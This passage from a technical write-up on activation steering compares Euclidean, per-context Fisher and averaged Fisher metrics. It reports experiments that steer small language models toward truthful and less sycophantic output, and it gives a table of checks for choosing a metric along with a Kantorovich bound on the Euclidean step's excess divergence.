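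Picozzi tested the averaged matrix on four models with 410 million to 1.5 billion parameters. He used four donor prompts to compute a change intended to make the model either prefer true statements or be less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with the user). The metric was the matrix averaged over four reference prompts, with damping at 3% of the largest eigenvalue. He then added the same change to eight new prompts without further calculation. The average effect on the new prompts was in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, objective and size of change.

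He measured the side effects of steering as the KL divergence over continuations of the reference prompts. For the same effect on the donor prompts, Euclidean steering produced 2.9 to 6.3 times as much divergence as the averaged metric. Using a Fisher matrix averaged over the donor prompts instead produced at least twice as much divergence as the averaged metric. This comparison supports choosing reference contexts to match the behaviour one wants to protect.

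This evidence is limited here because Picozzi made the changes about 45 per cent of the way through each network, so his matrix also includes the effect of the later layers. He measured the side effects on continuations of the same four prompts that defined the metric, so the experiment doesn't show how well the protection extends to other texts. Xu also used an averaged Fisher matrix, in compression experiments at the final layer, and found that it rarely did better than C.

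### A guide to the choice

The right metric depends on what someone wants to know or change. Each choice has a check that can show it to be wrong.

| Purpose | Metric | Check | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure or minimize the effect of one change in one context | F(h) | Compute the new prediction and compare the exact KL divergence and the concept's probability with what the quadratic form and the score suggest | The KL divergence differs greatly from ½δᵀFδ, or the score rises and the concept's probability does not |
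| Compare concept directions when no context is given | C | Shuffle the unembedding vectors among the tokens, and separately recompute C with tokens weighted by frequency | The pattern of angles survives the shuffle, or changes greatly with the weights |
| Find one change to reuse in many contexts | E[F(h)] | Measure the exact KL divergence on contexts outside the reference set, at the same effect on the output as a Euclidean step | The advantage over the Euclidean step disappears, or a few contexts have very high costs |

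If the exact divergence doesn't match the quadratic form, the step is probably too large to use one value of F, and recomputing F along the path may be enough to fix this. If the score doesn't match the output, recomputing F won't help, and the probe needs to be replaced.

It is also worth checking whether the choice matters at all. For the same small rise in score, the KL divergence of the Euclidean step exceeds the minimum by the factor

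(βᵀFβ)(βᵀF⁻¹β) / (β·β)²

If β is an eigenvector of F, the factor is 1 and both metrics select the same step. By Kantorovich's inequality, the factor is at most (κ + 1)²/(4κ), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of F. In the first context of the four-token model, β = (1, 1, 0) gives a factor of 3.58, close to the upper bound of 3.65.

Picozzi used the gradient of the desired output change as the probe and computed a damped version of this factor before making 3,515 changes in 11 models. The measured advantage was typically 0.967 times the predicted one. The measured advantage averaged 11.8 a quarter of the way through the network and 6.6 at three quarters, so it may be even smaller at the final layer. Consistent with this trend, *FishBack*, which applies F at earlier layers, found no significant advantage over the Euclidean step at the deepest layers it tested in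 two eight-billion-parameter models.
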